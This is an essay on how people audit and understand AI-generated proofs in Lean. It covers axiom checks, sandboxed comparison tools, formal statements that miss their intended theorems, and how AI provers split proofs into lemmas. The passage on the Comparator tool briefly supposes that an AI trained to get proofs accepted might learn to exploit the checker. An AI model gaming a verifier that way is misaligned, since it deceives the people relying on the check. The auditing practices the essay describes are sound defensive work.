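These studies give stronger evidence that division helps people summarise a solution and locate a known fault than that it helps them notice a subtle error. The code reviewers found no more defects when the change was split, Ought's judges missed gaps between the steps, and the one favourable result on noticing errors comes from school geometry.

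Knowing where to look still helps somewhat, especially if errors cluster in the hardest parts. We'd expect four errors in the 200-lemma proof. If they occur only in the ten hardest lemmas, each of those has a 40% chance of containing one. After one reading of the whole proof, the chance that at least one error remains is about 57%. A second independent reading of only those ten lemmas lowers it to about 15%, the same as after a second reading of all 200 when the errors were spread evenly.

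Readers must still be able to recognise a mistake in a hard lemma. In its failed proof for problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro itself identified the key point, but then cited a theorem as if it held everywhere. The theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions that are negligible in a precise sense. The referees noticed the error, but Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have had trouble isolating it.

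## When a machine checks every step, what must a person still read?

A proof assistant's kernel checks the hardest lemma as strictly as the easiest one, so it catches a gap at the key step. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code.

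However, the kernel accepts a valid proof of any formal statement, even if that statement isn't the theorem the reader has in mind. For about 38 of the 290 results, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. To know what a machine-checked development proves, a person must therefore still read the formal statement and the definitions it rests on, which together form the audit surface.

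### How to audit a Lean proof

Suppose an AI system delivers a large Lean project and reports that it proves Euclid's theorem. An auditor starts by compiling it in a sandbox to keep the unknown code away from her own files. Even compiling can be difficult. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, it asked the Xena post's author to look at the code. The author refused to make any claim about the code before seeing it compile, but their machine ran out of memory. It eventually compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

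Next, the auditor lists the axioms, which are the statements that the proof assumes. This exposes two shortcuts. A Lean author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will compile the file with only a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, which could be the theorem itself. As *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains, Lean keeps `sorry` as a term in the finished proof, so the command `#print axioms` can detect it. An ordinary Mathlib proof needs at most three axioms:

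- `propext` makes equivalent statements equal.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once someone has grouped them together.
- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any collection that isn't empty.

The auditor then runs the proof through a second kernel, in case the first has a bug. Xena links to a post-mortem from August 2026 about a soundness bug in Lean. A second kernel such as nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, would catch such a bug unless it had the same bug itself.

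A project can also change what a statement means, for instance by redefining a symbol. The auditor therefore writes the statement herself, in a file that contains none of the AI system's code:

```
import Mathlib

theorem infinitely_many (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  sorry
```

Here `sorry` marks the gap that the AI system's proof has to fill. To confirm that it does, the official guide from Lean recommends a tool called Comparator. It builds the AI system's project in a sandbox and exports the finished proof. Outside the sandbox, where the project's code can't interfere, it replays the proof in the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the auditor's. A short configuration file, in the format shown on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, tells Comparator what to compare and which axioms to allow:

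```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["infinitely_many"],
  "permitted_axioms":
    ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"]
}
```

SafeVerify, another tool on Reservoir, also compares a solution with a file of unproved statements. According to Lean's guide, Comparator is necessary only when the risk is high, as in proof marketplaces or competitions with large rewards. AI-written proofs are arguably high-risk too, since a system trained to get proofs accepted may learn to exploit the checker.

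So far the work has taken a lot of computing but little mathematical judgement. In the last step, an expert reads the statement and its definitions and decides whether they express the intended theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance, in which aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a proof.

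### How much is left to read

The statement of Euclid's theorem takes two lines because Mathlib already defines primes. When Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, a statement can be very long. Xena describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous geometry problem, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. These definitions cover all the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit into none of the classification's infinite families. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions carefully.

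The most detailed measurements of an audit surface come from a preprint by Kallel and El Louadi (2026), *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. They examined a repository of Lean proofs of ten research results that OpenAI published in August 2026. OpenAI had put the statements in twelve separate files, ready for Comparator. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statement files 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The repository is public, so anyone can repeat the count.

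The statement files are short, but they contain 218 local definitions, written for this release instead of imported from Mathlib. The number varies widely from one result to another:

| Statement | Local definitions |
|---|---|
| Spherical codes | 60 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 |
| Non-sofic group | 3 |

Many people have read and used Mathlib's definition of a prime, but a local definition may have had no human reader. In its records, OpenAI describes the whole development as "agent-reviewed", though Kallel and El Louadi note that this doesn't prove no person read the statements.

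Small risks add up across definitions, as they do across the lemmas of a long proof. If, for illustration, each definition had a 1% chance of containing an overlooked mistake, a statement with three definitions would have about a 3% chance of containing one, and the Connes statement about 20%. Definitions also differ greatly in difficulty, which neither their number nor the file size measures.

Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. But they don't report how many of the 218 definitions had a counterpart in Mathlib, and OpenAI had to write its own where there was none.

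### How a formal statement can miss its target

Kallel and El Louadi sort the possible mismatches into six types, one of which concerns the order of "for every" and "there is". Their example comes from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. A packing can fill slightly more than that of a finite region, so Thomas Hales proved that the density inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r for some constant c. In 2017 N. Scharf pointed out that Hales's formulation lets c depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement has one c for all packings.

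If c = 10 works for every packing, then no packing fills more than about 75.05% of a ball of radius 1,000. If each packing has its own c, the theorem gives no such common limit, because another packing might need a larger c. Both versions imply the Kepler conjecture, since c/r shrinks to zero for any one packing as r grows, but someone who wants a bound on all packings in a ball of a fixed size needs the version with a single c.

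This use of finite regions is also an example of a second type, a deliberate change in the statement being proved. The usual conjecture is about density in all of space, but Hales's project formalised a statement about a finite container with an error term. An informal argument connects the two, so a person must also check that argument.

The third type is a local definition that differs from the standard one. Kallel and El Louadi say this could happen in the 218 definitions, but they don't claim that any of them is wrong.

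A statement can also cover fewer cases than it should. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, and "for every" ranges over one level at a time. The Connes statement defines property (T), a condition on groups, in terms of how a group can act on certain spaces, but it includes only spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether this matters. The restriction seems harmless for countable groups, because any failure of the property already occurs on a space with a countable basis, and the lowest universe contains copies of all such spaces. This argument is short, but the auditor has to know both the mathematics and Lean's universes to make it.

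Results about computation carry the added risk that computational concepts are encoded incorrectly. The closest vector problem asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point, and some modern cryptography depends on related problems being hard. OpenAI's statement about the problem's difficulty includes its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. If those definitions were wrong, the theorem could be valid but of no use to cryptographers.

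### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The last of the six types comes from a dispute over one of the ten results. Alain Connes conjectured that certain infinite groups can be recovered from their group von Neumann algebras, which are built from the groups. Each group must have property (T), and every element x except the identity must have infinitely many distinct conjugates gxg⁻¹. A counterexample is a pair of different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. OpenAI's model produced a claimed counterexample.

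Within a day, a critic claimed to have traced the whole Lean development and found that the groups fail the condition on conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the claim, and commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The critique looked machine-written, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. At least three independent machine-generated counterexamples to the conjecture were also circulating, and some people asked language models which side was right. When Kallel and El Louadi retrieved the repository on 28 August, the dispute was unresolved, and they knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed the 223-line statement.

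Kallel and El Louadi describe the mismatch as a condition that a construction formally satisfies, but perhaps not in the intended sense. They think an auditor can't settle this doubt by reading the statement alone. That seems too pessimistic for the Connes result. The theorem only claims that groups with certain properties exist, and Kallel and El Louadi themselves report that the condition on conjugates is one of those properties and that the file defines it in the standard way. If the kernel is sound and the definitions are right, groups that fail the condition can't have passed, however the accompanying paper describes them. A critic would have to find a wrong definition, an illegitimate axiom or a fault in the kernel. The doubt would be harder to settle if the theorem were about one particular object, because the auditor would then have to check that Lean's version of the object was the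 intended one.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this episode with OpenAI's May result on the unit distance problem. Five mathematicians published a version of that result for human readers on the day it was announced. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that expert judgement is now the scarce resource. Two cases from one company can't establish this, and four weeks is a short time for mathematicians to settle a disputed result. But the Connes case shows that a short statement file doesn't help much if nobody qualified reads it.

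### The Yang–Mills proof

In the next example, five qualified people did read the statement. Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems is to prove that the quantum version of the theory exists and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI says that its models produced a natural-language proof of existence on 9 September 2026 and finished a Lean version on 16 October. It announced the result ten days later and left a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, to assess the material before its release.

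OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory is 1,147 pages long in natural language, and the Lean version has about a million lines. In their second statement on the *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, from 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the formal definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and comparing the formalisation with the informal text. They had reason to check, because a Cambridge team had just found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof didn't correspond to its paper, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. On 10 November the Yang–Mills committee said it was satisfied with the formalisation. Its members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page text, according to Mint.

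The committee revealed in its fourth statement, on 25 November, that the first version of the formal theorem was inadequate. Douglas and colleagues wrote that it was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore devised stronger tests of its own, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. On the same day, it released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, after critics objected to its withholding the proof during the review.

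The committee found the theorem's weakness by comparing its statement with what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, which didn't require understanding all 1,147 pages. Rechecking the proof with kernels would not have exposed the weakness, because the proof was valid.

People still disagree about whether the stronger theorem solves the existence half of the prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, had already asked in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* how anyone could establish existence in infinite space without knowing enough about the theory to tell whether it has a mass gap. After the committee released the Lean code, he objected that Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the problem excludes the kind of existence that OpenAI had proved.

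The excluded kind is "weak existence", which relies on compactness. Mathematicians often try to construct a quantum theory as the limit of simpler approximations. A compactness argument can show that some sequence of approximations converges, without showing that all of them approach the same limit. Similarly, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … stays between 0 and 1, so compactness guarantees that part of it converges, but one part converges to 0 and another to 1. Jaffe and Witten accept such an argument only if other techniques also establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms for a quantum field theory. Woit says that OpenAI has not established the mass gap or anything comparable. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it proves neither the mass gap nor the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills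 Claim*.

The exception allows for a reply, since the committee's tests might establish enough about the limit. But the fourth statement says the tests are meant to check whether the theory is Yang–Mills theory, and it doesn't mention the exclusion, even though Jaffe is on the committee. Witten has called the proof a "very important milestone", but he wasn't answering Woit, and a result can be a milestone without meeting the terms of the prize. Jaffe and Witten's description says that even a construction in a finite volume would be a major breakthrough. On the public evidence, Woit's objection to calling the result half of the prize problem stands, but it doesn't make the Lean proof any less valid.

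### Can a proof show that a statement means the right thing?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that a machine can't do this last comparison, drawing on a debate from the 1970s and 1980s about computer programs. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it. They said formal proofs about programs were too long and tedious for anyone to read, so they could never be trusted in this way.

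James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a formal proof can only connect one formal object with another. It can show that a program, as a mathematical object, meets its specification, but not that a physical computer will behave as the specification requires, because a physical computer isn't a formal object. Kallel and El Louadi apply the same reasoning to the meaning of theorems. Suppose we want a machine to check that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. The machine can only compare formal objects, so someone must first write a formal version of Q, called S′. Even if the machine proves that S and S′ are equivalent, we still don't know that S′ expresses Q. Adding a third version leaves the same problem, so at some point a person has to judge whether a formal statement means what people intended.

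They add that machine checking removes a safeguard. A referee who works through a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and may notice that a definition is odd. When the kernel checks the proof instead, nobody makes this accidental check of the definitions.

This argument shows that some human judgement always remains, but not that it must be difficult or unreliable. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023), suggest that people can make it easier by testing a formal definition, proving facts that the definition ought to satisfy. If the facts are familiar and easy to state, a reader can learn a lot about a complicated definition without studying its details.

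Suppose an AI system's definition of "prime" accepts 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, along with every larger number that none of these six divides. The definition gives the right answer for every number up to 288 but wrongly accepts 289, which is 17 × 17. A reader who tested a hundred small numbers would find no errors. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes would still have a valid proof, because all the real primes still count. But an attempt to prove that a prime that divides a product must also divide one of the factors would fail, because 289 divides 17 × 17 without dividing 17.

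Among the whole numbers from 2 upwards, the primes are exactly the numbers with this property. If Lean proves that the AI system's definition is equivalent to it, the reader no longer has to study the original definition. Fetzer's argument still applies, because she has to judge whether the property describes the primes, but she only has to judge one familiar sentence. The Yang–Mills committee did something similar when it wrote tests that any genuine Yang–Mills theory should pass. Such tests work less well for a new concept, because nobody yet knows which facts to expect.

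Sometimes proving the main theorem also helps check the definitions. According to Xena, Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the classification of finite simple groups has the right formal statement. If the definition of one sporadic group had produced some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. A valid proof therefore makes a missing group very unlikely. But it would not reveal a definition that is too broad, because a list with extra entries can still be complete.

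## How do AI provers divide a proof, and do the pieces suit a reader?

An auditor who reads only the formal statement learns what an AI system has proved, but she has to read the proof to learn why it is true. The proof may already be divided into lemmas, because many AI provers work by splitting a theorem into smaller ones. But they split theorems to make proofs easier to find, which may not make the proofs easier to read.

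### From a draft to a checked proof

In the usual method, a language model plans the proof in ordinary mathematics, and Lean checks each piece:

```
prove(goal, depth):
  try to prove goal directly
  if Lean accepts a proof: return it
  if depth = limit: fail
  repeat a few times:
    draft a natural-language proof of goal
    write a Lean outline that derives goal
      from subgoals marked "sorry"
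    if Lean rejects the outline: repair it
    for each subgoal not yet in the store:
      if it looks false: revise the outline
      else: prove(subgoal, depth + 1)
            and store any proof found
    if every subgoal has a proof:
      fill the gaps and return the result
  fail
```

Euclid's theorem shows how this could go. Suppose a prover can't find the theorem in its library and fails to prove it directly. A hasty model might remember that the proof uses n! + 1 and write this outline:

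```
theorem euclid (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  have isBig : n < n.factorial + 1 := by
    sorry
  have isPrime : Nat.Prime (n.factorial + 1) := by
    sorry
  exact ⟨n.factorial + 1, isBig, isPrime⟩
```

Each `have` introduces a subgoal. Lean accepts the outline because the two subgoals together imply the theorem, but it doesn't check whether they are true. The prover proves `isBig` and stores the proof. It can't prove `isPrime`, and when it tries small numbers it finds that 4! + 1 is 25. It therefore revises the outline:

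```
theorem euclid (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  have hasDivisor : ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧
      p ∣ n.factorial + 1 := by
    sorry
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hdiv⟩ := hasDivisor
  have isLarger : n < p := by
    sorry
  exact ⟨p, isLarger, hp⟩
```

The prover can get `hasDivisor` from Mathlib's version of the lemma that every number above 1 has a prime divisor. If it fails to prove `isLarger` directly, it turns that subgoal into a separate theorem. The new theorem must assume that p is prime and divides n! + 1, because "n < p" is false for most choices of n and p. The prover then splits the theorem into three smaller claims, the steps Euclid's proof uses to rule out a p no greater than n. Once Lean has accepted these, the prover fills in the gaps and Lean checks the whole proof. The prover no longer needs the stored proof of `isBig`.

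An early version of this method, *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), split a theorem only once. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can split a theorem up to five levels deep. First, a model trained to write Lean tries four times to prove the theorem directly. If it fails, a general-purpose model searches Mathlib, drafts a proof and writes the outline. When the Lean model cannot prove a subgoal, the general-purpose model judges whether the subgoal is true and tries to write a short proof. The system splits the subgoal only if that proof also fails.

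Varambally and colleagues compared this system with others on 244 contest problems from a benchmark called miniF2F:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Lean model alone, 4 attempts | about 75% |
| Lean model alone, 8,192 attempts | 92.2% |
| General model alone, 16,384 attempts | 49.1% |
| Hilbert, using both models | 99.2% |

Some of Hilbert's advantage comes from combining two models with different strengths. But when Varambally and colleagues let only the Lean model prove subgoals, the success rate still rose with each extra level of splitting, so splitting itself seems to help. It can also take a lot of computation. With one choice of Lean model, the hardest problem took 27 million tokens.

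### How provers choose the pieces

Hilbert's instructions tell the general model to write subgoals that need only "1-3 basic tactics", the short commands from which people build Lean proofs. Each subgoal should ideally apply one known theorem. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) similarly has its language model draft a proof and then rearrange it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs. If the search fails, the model keeps the lemmas it has proved and writes new ones, considering both whether the strategy was wrong and whether the steps were too large.

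ByteDance built one of its provers around separate lemmas because, as *Seed-Prover* (2025) explains, it could then combine lemmas from different attempts. For the next version, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the company trained a separate model to write outlines. During training, an outline earned a reward of 1 if it met these conditions, and −1 otherwise:

- It contained at least three lemmas.
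- Lean accepted its structure.
- A language model found none of the lemmas false and gave the outline a quality score of at least 0.7.

The quality score depended partly on whether the outline followed the natural-language proof and whether its lemmas were easier than the theorem. The second outline for Euclid's theorem would earn −1 because it has only two subgoals.

*ProofCompass* (2025) comes closer to the lemmas a reader might choose. It prompts a language model to select up to five lemmas that represent the key steps of the natural-language proof, in the order the proof uses them. The lemmas must still be provable on their own, and they are meant to guide another prover.

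By the end of 2025, these methods worked well on contest problems. Hilbert solved 70% of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the undergraduate Putnam competition. Seed-Prover 1.5 later solved 88% of them, as well as 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 competition within nine hours. Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results don't measure whether anyone can follow the proofs.

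AI provers may divide a proof into pieces that don't suit a reader. They often look for lemmas with very short proofs, and a reader gains little from skipping a proof of three commands. They also don't need a lemma to be useful elsewhere. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes provers' lemmas as scaffolding for one problem, which the provers often discard afterwards.

Recursion helps somewhat, because a reader could read only the top-level outline, as she could with one of Lamport's structured proofs. But Hilbert splits a subgoal only after direct attempts to prove it fail, so the levels show which steps were hard to prove automatically. A step that one automated command can settle may still be the one that a reader most needs explained.

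### Four lemmas and no theorem

Proving some lemmas doesn't guarantee that they lead to the theorem. In *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lau (2026) gave Aristotle a notoriously hard Olympiad problem. A grasshopper starts at 0 and makes n jumps to the right, using n different whole-number lengths once each. There are n − 1 forbidden points, and its finishing point isn't one of them. The task is to prove that some order of the jumps avoids every forbidden point. For example, with jumps of 1 and 2 and a forbidden point at 1, the grasshopper must jump 2 first.

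After about eight hours, Aristotle returned a Lean file with four proved lemmas. They support the following argument:

1. Choose the order of jumps for which the landing points that aren't forbidden have the largest sum.
2. Suppose the grasshopper is at P, and its next two jumps are x and y. Swapping them changes only one landing point, from P + x to P + y.
3. If P + x is forbidden and P + y isn't, the swap makes the sum larger, which contradicts the choice in step 1. So if P + x is forbidden, P + y must be forbidden too.

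To finish the proof this way, Aristotle would have had to show that such swaps produce at least n different forbidden points, one more than there are. It didn't, and the file has only a `sorry` where the proof of the main theorem should be.

The file doesn't state the missing count as a lemma. In Hilbert's method, Lean must first accept a derivation of the theorem from its subgoals, so any remaining gap has a precise statement. Here, nothing in Lean connects the four lemmas to the theorem. Aristotle reported the gap in a separate summary, and this was only one attempt at one problem. But a reader who counted the proved lemmas could easily think the proof was nearly complete when the hardest part was missing.

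### What the AxiomProver team had to rewrite

Even a complete proof may need a lot of work before people can read it. In *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) gave their company's AxiomProver a new theorem about Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for sums of powers. Roughly, the theorem is that almost every prime p divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄, B₆ and so on, up to an index a little below √p. AxiomProver wrote the formal statement and proved it without human help, in about 3,500 lines of Lean.

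The main idea of the published proof fits in a paragraph. A prime is called bad if it divides one of these numerators, so every bad prime divides the product of all the relevant numerators. A number of a given size can have only so many different prime divisors, so a limit on the size of the product also limits the number of bad primes. This limit is low enough that bad primes make up a vanishing share of all primes.

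To bound the numerators, the proof also needs a bound on the denominators. This follows from the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, a classical result that gives the denominators exactly. For example, B₁₂ is −691/2730, and 2730 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 13, the product of the primes that are one more than a divisor of 12. Chen and colleagues' paper cites a textbook for this theorem, while AxiomProver's derivation of the bound takes over 1,000 lines, more than a quarter of the file.

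A reader who recognises the result can skip those lines, but she would have more trouble with the rest of the file. Chen and colleagues say that AxiomProver's proof did not at first resemble the one in their paper. Lean code spells out routine bookkeeping, and it often follows the lemmas and commands that suit the library instead of the route that best explains the result. Chen and colleagues therefore had to work through the code, recover the ideas and write a new account for human readers, all without using AI. The methods were already standard for specialists, which presumably made the ideas easier to recover than those in a proof built on new methods.

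### Nearly two million lines on Hamilton's theorem

In 1982 Richard Hamilton proved that if a closed three-dimensional space can have a geometry with positive Ricci curvature (a kind of average curvature in each direction), it can also have one with the same positive curvature everywhere, as a sphere does. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) describes a version of this result written with the help of AI agents. The release has 1,945,081 lines of Lean, which would take more than 22 days to read at one line per second without stopping.

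Chow and colleagues describe a workflow that starts from the final theorem and works downwards. When a proof needs a missing fact, an agent leaves a gap, and Lean shows what statement must be proved to fill it. That statement becomes a new lemma, and Lean checks that the larger proof works if the lemma is true before anyone tries to prove the lemma. Other agents look for counterexamples to proposed lemmas.

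Each lemma is "consumer-minimal", meaning that it states only what the proof using it requires. This helps prevent an agent from trying to prove something stronger than the available facts support. Euclid's theorem shows the disadvantage. The subgoal `hasDivisor` states only that n! + 1 has a prime divisor, which is all the main proof needs. The usual lemma covers every number above 1. It is just as easy to prove, and readers may already know it and can reuse it elsewhere.

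In the Hamilton project, Chow and colleagues consider the statements of some important internal results about differential equations "too entangled with implementation data to be presented as general theorems". Such a lemma can be correct but of little use to a reader, because she can't understand its statement without learning how the surrounding code works. Judging it separately from the rest therefore saves her much less effort.

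People chose the proof's overall route, and Chow and colleagues present the final argument in seven steps. The first constructs Hamilton's Ricci flow, which changes the geometry over time. The later steps magnify the places where curvature becomes very large and study the limit. A specialist can follow these steps without reading most of the code. They are probably easier to follow than the supporting lemmas because people chose them, although nobody has tested this on readers.

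### Attempts to improve the pieces

One way to get better pieces is to put standard results in the library before a prover needs them. If Mathlib had contained the bound on denominators ready to use, AxiomProver could have cited it. Liu and colleagues built MathlibLemma to find such "folklore" lemmas, which mathematicians use without comment but which may be missing from the library.

One system gave GPT-5.1 109 Mathlib files and asked it to propose missing facts. The model made 9,148 suggestions. After the system removed those that seemed false, wouldn't compile or were trivial, 4,028 remained, and several AI models together proved 1,506 of them. To see whether the unproved suggestions were true, experts tried to prove 138 of them and succeeded with 107. Most of the other 31 lacked a necessary condition.

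Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but people have to decide whether it is worth keeping. Liu and colleagues chose six of the proved lemmas, tidied their names and proofs, and submitted them to Mathlib. Reviewers accepted three and rejected one as redundant, and Liu and colleagues did not pursue the other two. One of the accepted lemmas states that if two random variables are equal except with probability zero, they have the same central moments, such as the variance. A reader who knows probability would recognise this at once. But because the six lemmas were hand-picked, they are weak evidence about the other 1,500. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the new lemmas made any later proof easier to find or understand.

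People can also choose the main pieces before the formal work begins. In many large Lean projects, they write a blueprint, a natural-language proof divided into definitions and lemmas that link to their formal versions. A graph shows how the results depend on one another and which already have a Lean proof. Terence Tao's project to formalise a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture used a blueprint. Liu and colleagues report that Tao found the mathematically interesting parts comparatively easy to formalise, while the "technical obvious steps" took the longest.

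This suggests having people choose the main lemmas and machines fill in the obvious steps below them. Readers could then follow just the blueprint. But the graph measures only how much of the proof is finished, so a team can complete every item on it without learning whether outsiders understand the argument.

Other tools shorten a proof after the machine has found it. Aristotle removes unnecessary steps and condenses its proofs, and the developers of ProofOptimizer trained a language model specifically to shorten Lean proofs. Removing dead ends, such as the unused proof of `isBig`, surely helps a reader. But length is a poor measure of clarity. Mathlib already contains Euclid's theorem, so the proof can shrink to one line:

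```
exact Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n + 1)
```

This is far shorter than the outline with `hasDivisor` and `isLarger`, but it does not indicate why there are infinitely many primes. A tool that minimises length would still select it over the outline.

Refactoring reorganises a development without changing what it proves, and it may make the code longer. For example, someone could replace `hasDivisor` with the general lemma about every number above 1. Chow and colleagues plan to do this on a larger scale, turning stable results from the Hamilton project into general statements for easier maintenance and for reuse in other projects. To test whether such changes also help people understand a proof, researchers would have to compare how well readers of the versions before and after can explain the argument or find a planted mistake.

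## What does it take for people to understand an AI proof?

Mathematicians accept two major results that OpenAI's models produced in 2026, but they have learned much more from the first. In May, a model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, and nine mathematicians explained the proof in a few pages. In September, OpenAI released a 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow, and two weeks later experts were still struggling to learn anything from it.

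### The unit distance proof

If n points are spaced one unit apart along a line, n − 1 pairs of them are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that certain grids in the plane have slightly more such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement in the plane has many more, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) such pairs. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding, for one fixed ε, arbitrarily large sets with more than n^(1+ε) pairs.

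The proof extends Erdős's grid. Treat the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i² = −1. Two grid points are √65 apart if the step between them, a + bi, satisfies a² + b² = 65. We can find such steps by splitting the primes 5 and 13:

- 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
- 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a step of length √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and 4² + 7² = 65, while (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and 8² + 1² = 65. Counting rotations, there are 16 such steps. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, every point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance 1. Adding another prime that splits, such as 17, doubles this to 32.

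Each new prime also makes the steps longer, so the grid needs more points. A rough calculation in Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) shows the trade-off. With t primes of size about T, the grid has about n = T^t points, and each point has about 2^t = n^(log 2/log T) neighbours. That is about n^0.15 if the primes are near 100 and n^0.05 if they are near a million. Erdős needed more and more primes, and therefore larger ones, so his exponent slowly falls towards zero.

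OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Adding √3, for example, gives numbers of the form a + bi + c√3 + di√3, which are still points in the plane. Each of these numbers is described by four whole numbers, so the system has degree 4. A prime can split into as many factors as the degree, so a higher degree gives more choices without larger primes. In Tao's rough calculation, the exponent then stops falling, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

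However, larger number systems often lack unique factorisation, so a choice of factors may not multiply to a number in the system. The proof therefore sorts the choices into classes, where any two choices in the same class can be combined into a number in the system. If there are h classes, the largest contains at least 1/h of the choices, so the argument works as long as h grows more slowly than the number of choices. To keep h small enough, the proof uses infinite sequences of number systems that Golod and Shafarevich constructed in 1964.

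### What the nine mathematicians changed

An AI model produced the mathematics for a disproof of the unit distance conjecture in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The resulting proof was already fairly readable, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified it further in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

The AI's version used many primes once each, so it had to make all of them split while keeping h small. After reading it, Will Sawin noticed that one prime is enough if the proof uses it repeatedly. This also works in Erdős's grid, where 5² gives three choices: (2 + i)², (2 + i)(2 − i) and (2 − i)². In general, the k-th power of a prime gives k + 1 choices. Alon and colleagues used powers of 101. Their exponent is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture. By July, others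 had raised the exponent to almost 1.036.

They also arranged the proof around two lemmas:

- The first is about geometry. Suppose a lattice, which is a regular grid in many dimensions, has enough points whose complex coordinates all have size 1. Then part of the lattice gives a set in the plane with many unit distances.
- The second is about arithmetic. If enough primes split in a number system, and h is not too large, then the system contains many fractions of size 1 whose denominators stay under control.

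Each lemma takes about a paragraph to prove. A reader can check the first lemma without knowing about prime factorisation, and the second without thinking about sets of points in the plane. For the sequences of number systems, the paper cites a textbook, as readers of Euclid cite the lemma about prime divisors.

Victor Wang, one of the nine, writes that the argument fits in a few pages for readers who have taken a first or second graduate course in algebraic number theory. He thinks this made checking relatively smooth, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer version in detail. The proof could be this short because its main tools were already in the literature. But Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objects that the AI's paper didn't properly cite closely related work. Such citations give credit and help specialists recognize the parts of a proof they already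 know.

### Proof digestion

Tao calls this kind of work "digestion". *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, in which he divides the life of a proof into generation, verification, exposition, publication and canonicalisation. Canonicalisation is the stage at which a result becomes part of what later generations learn. AI systems are already strong at generation and are quickly improving at verification, but the later stages still need people.

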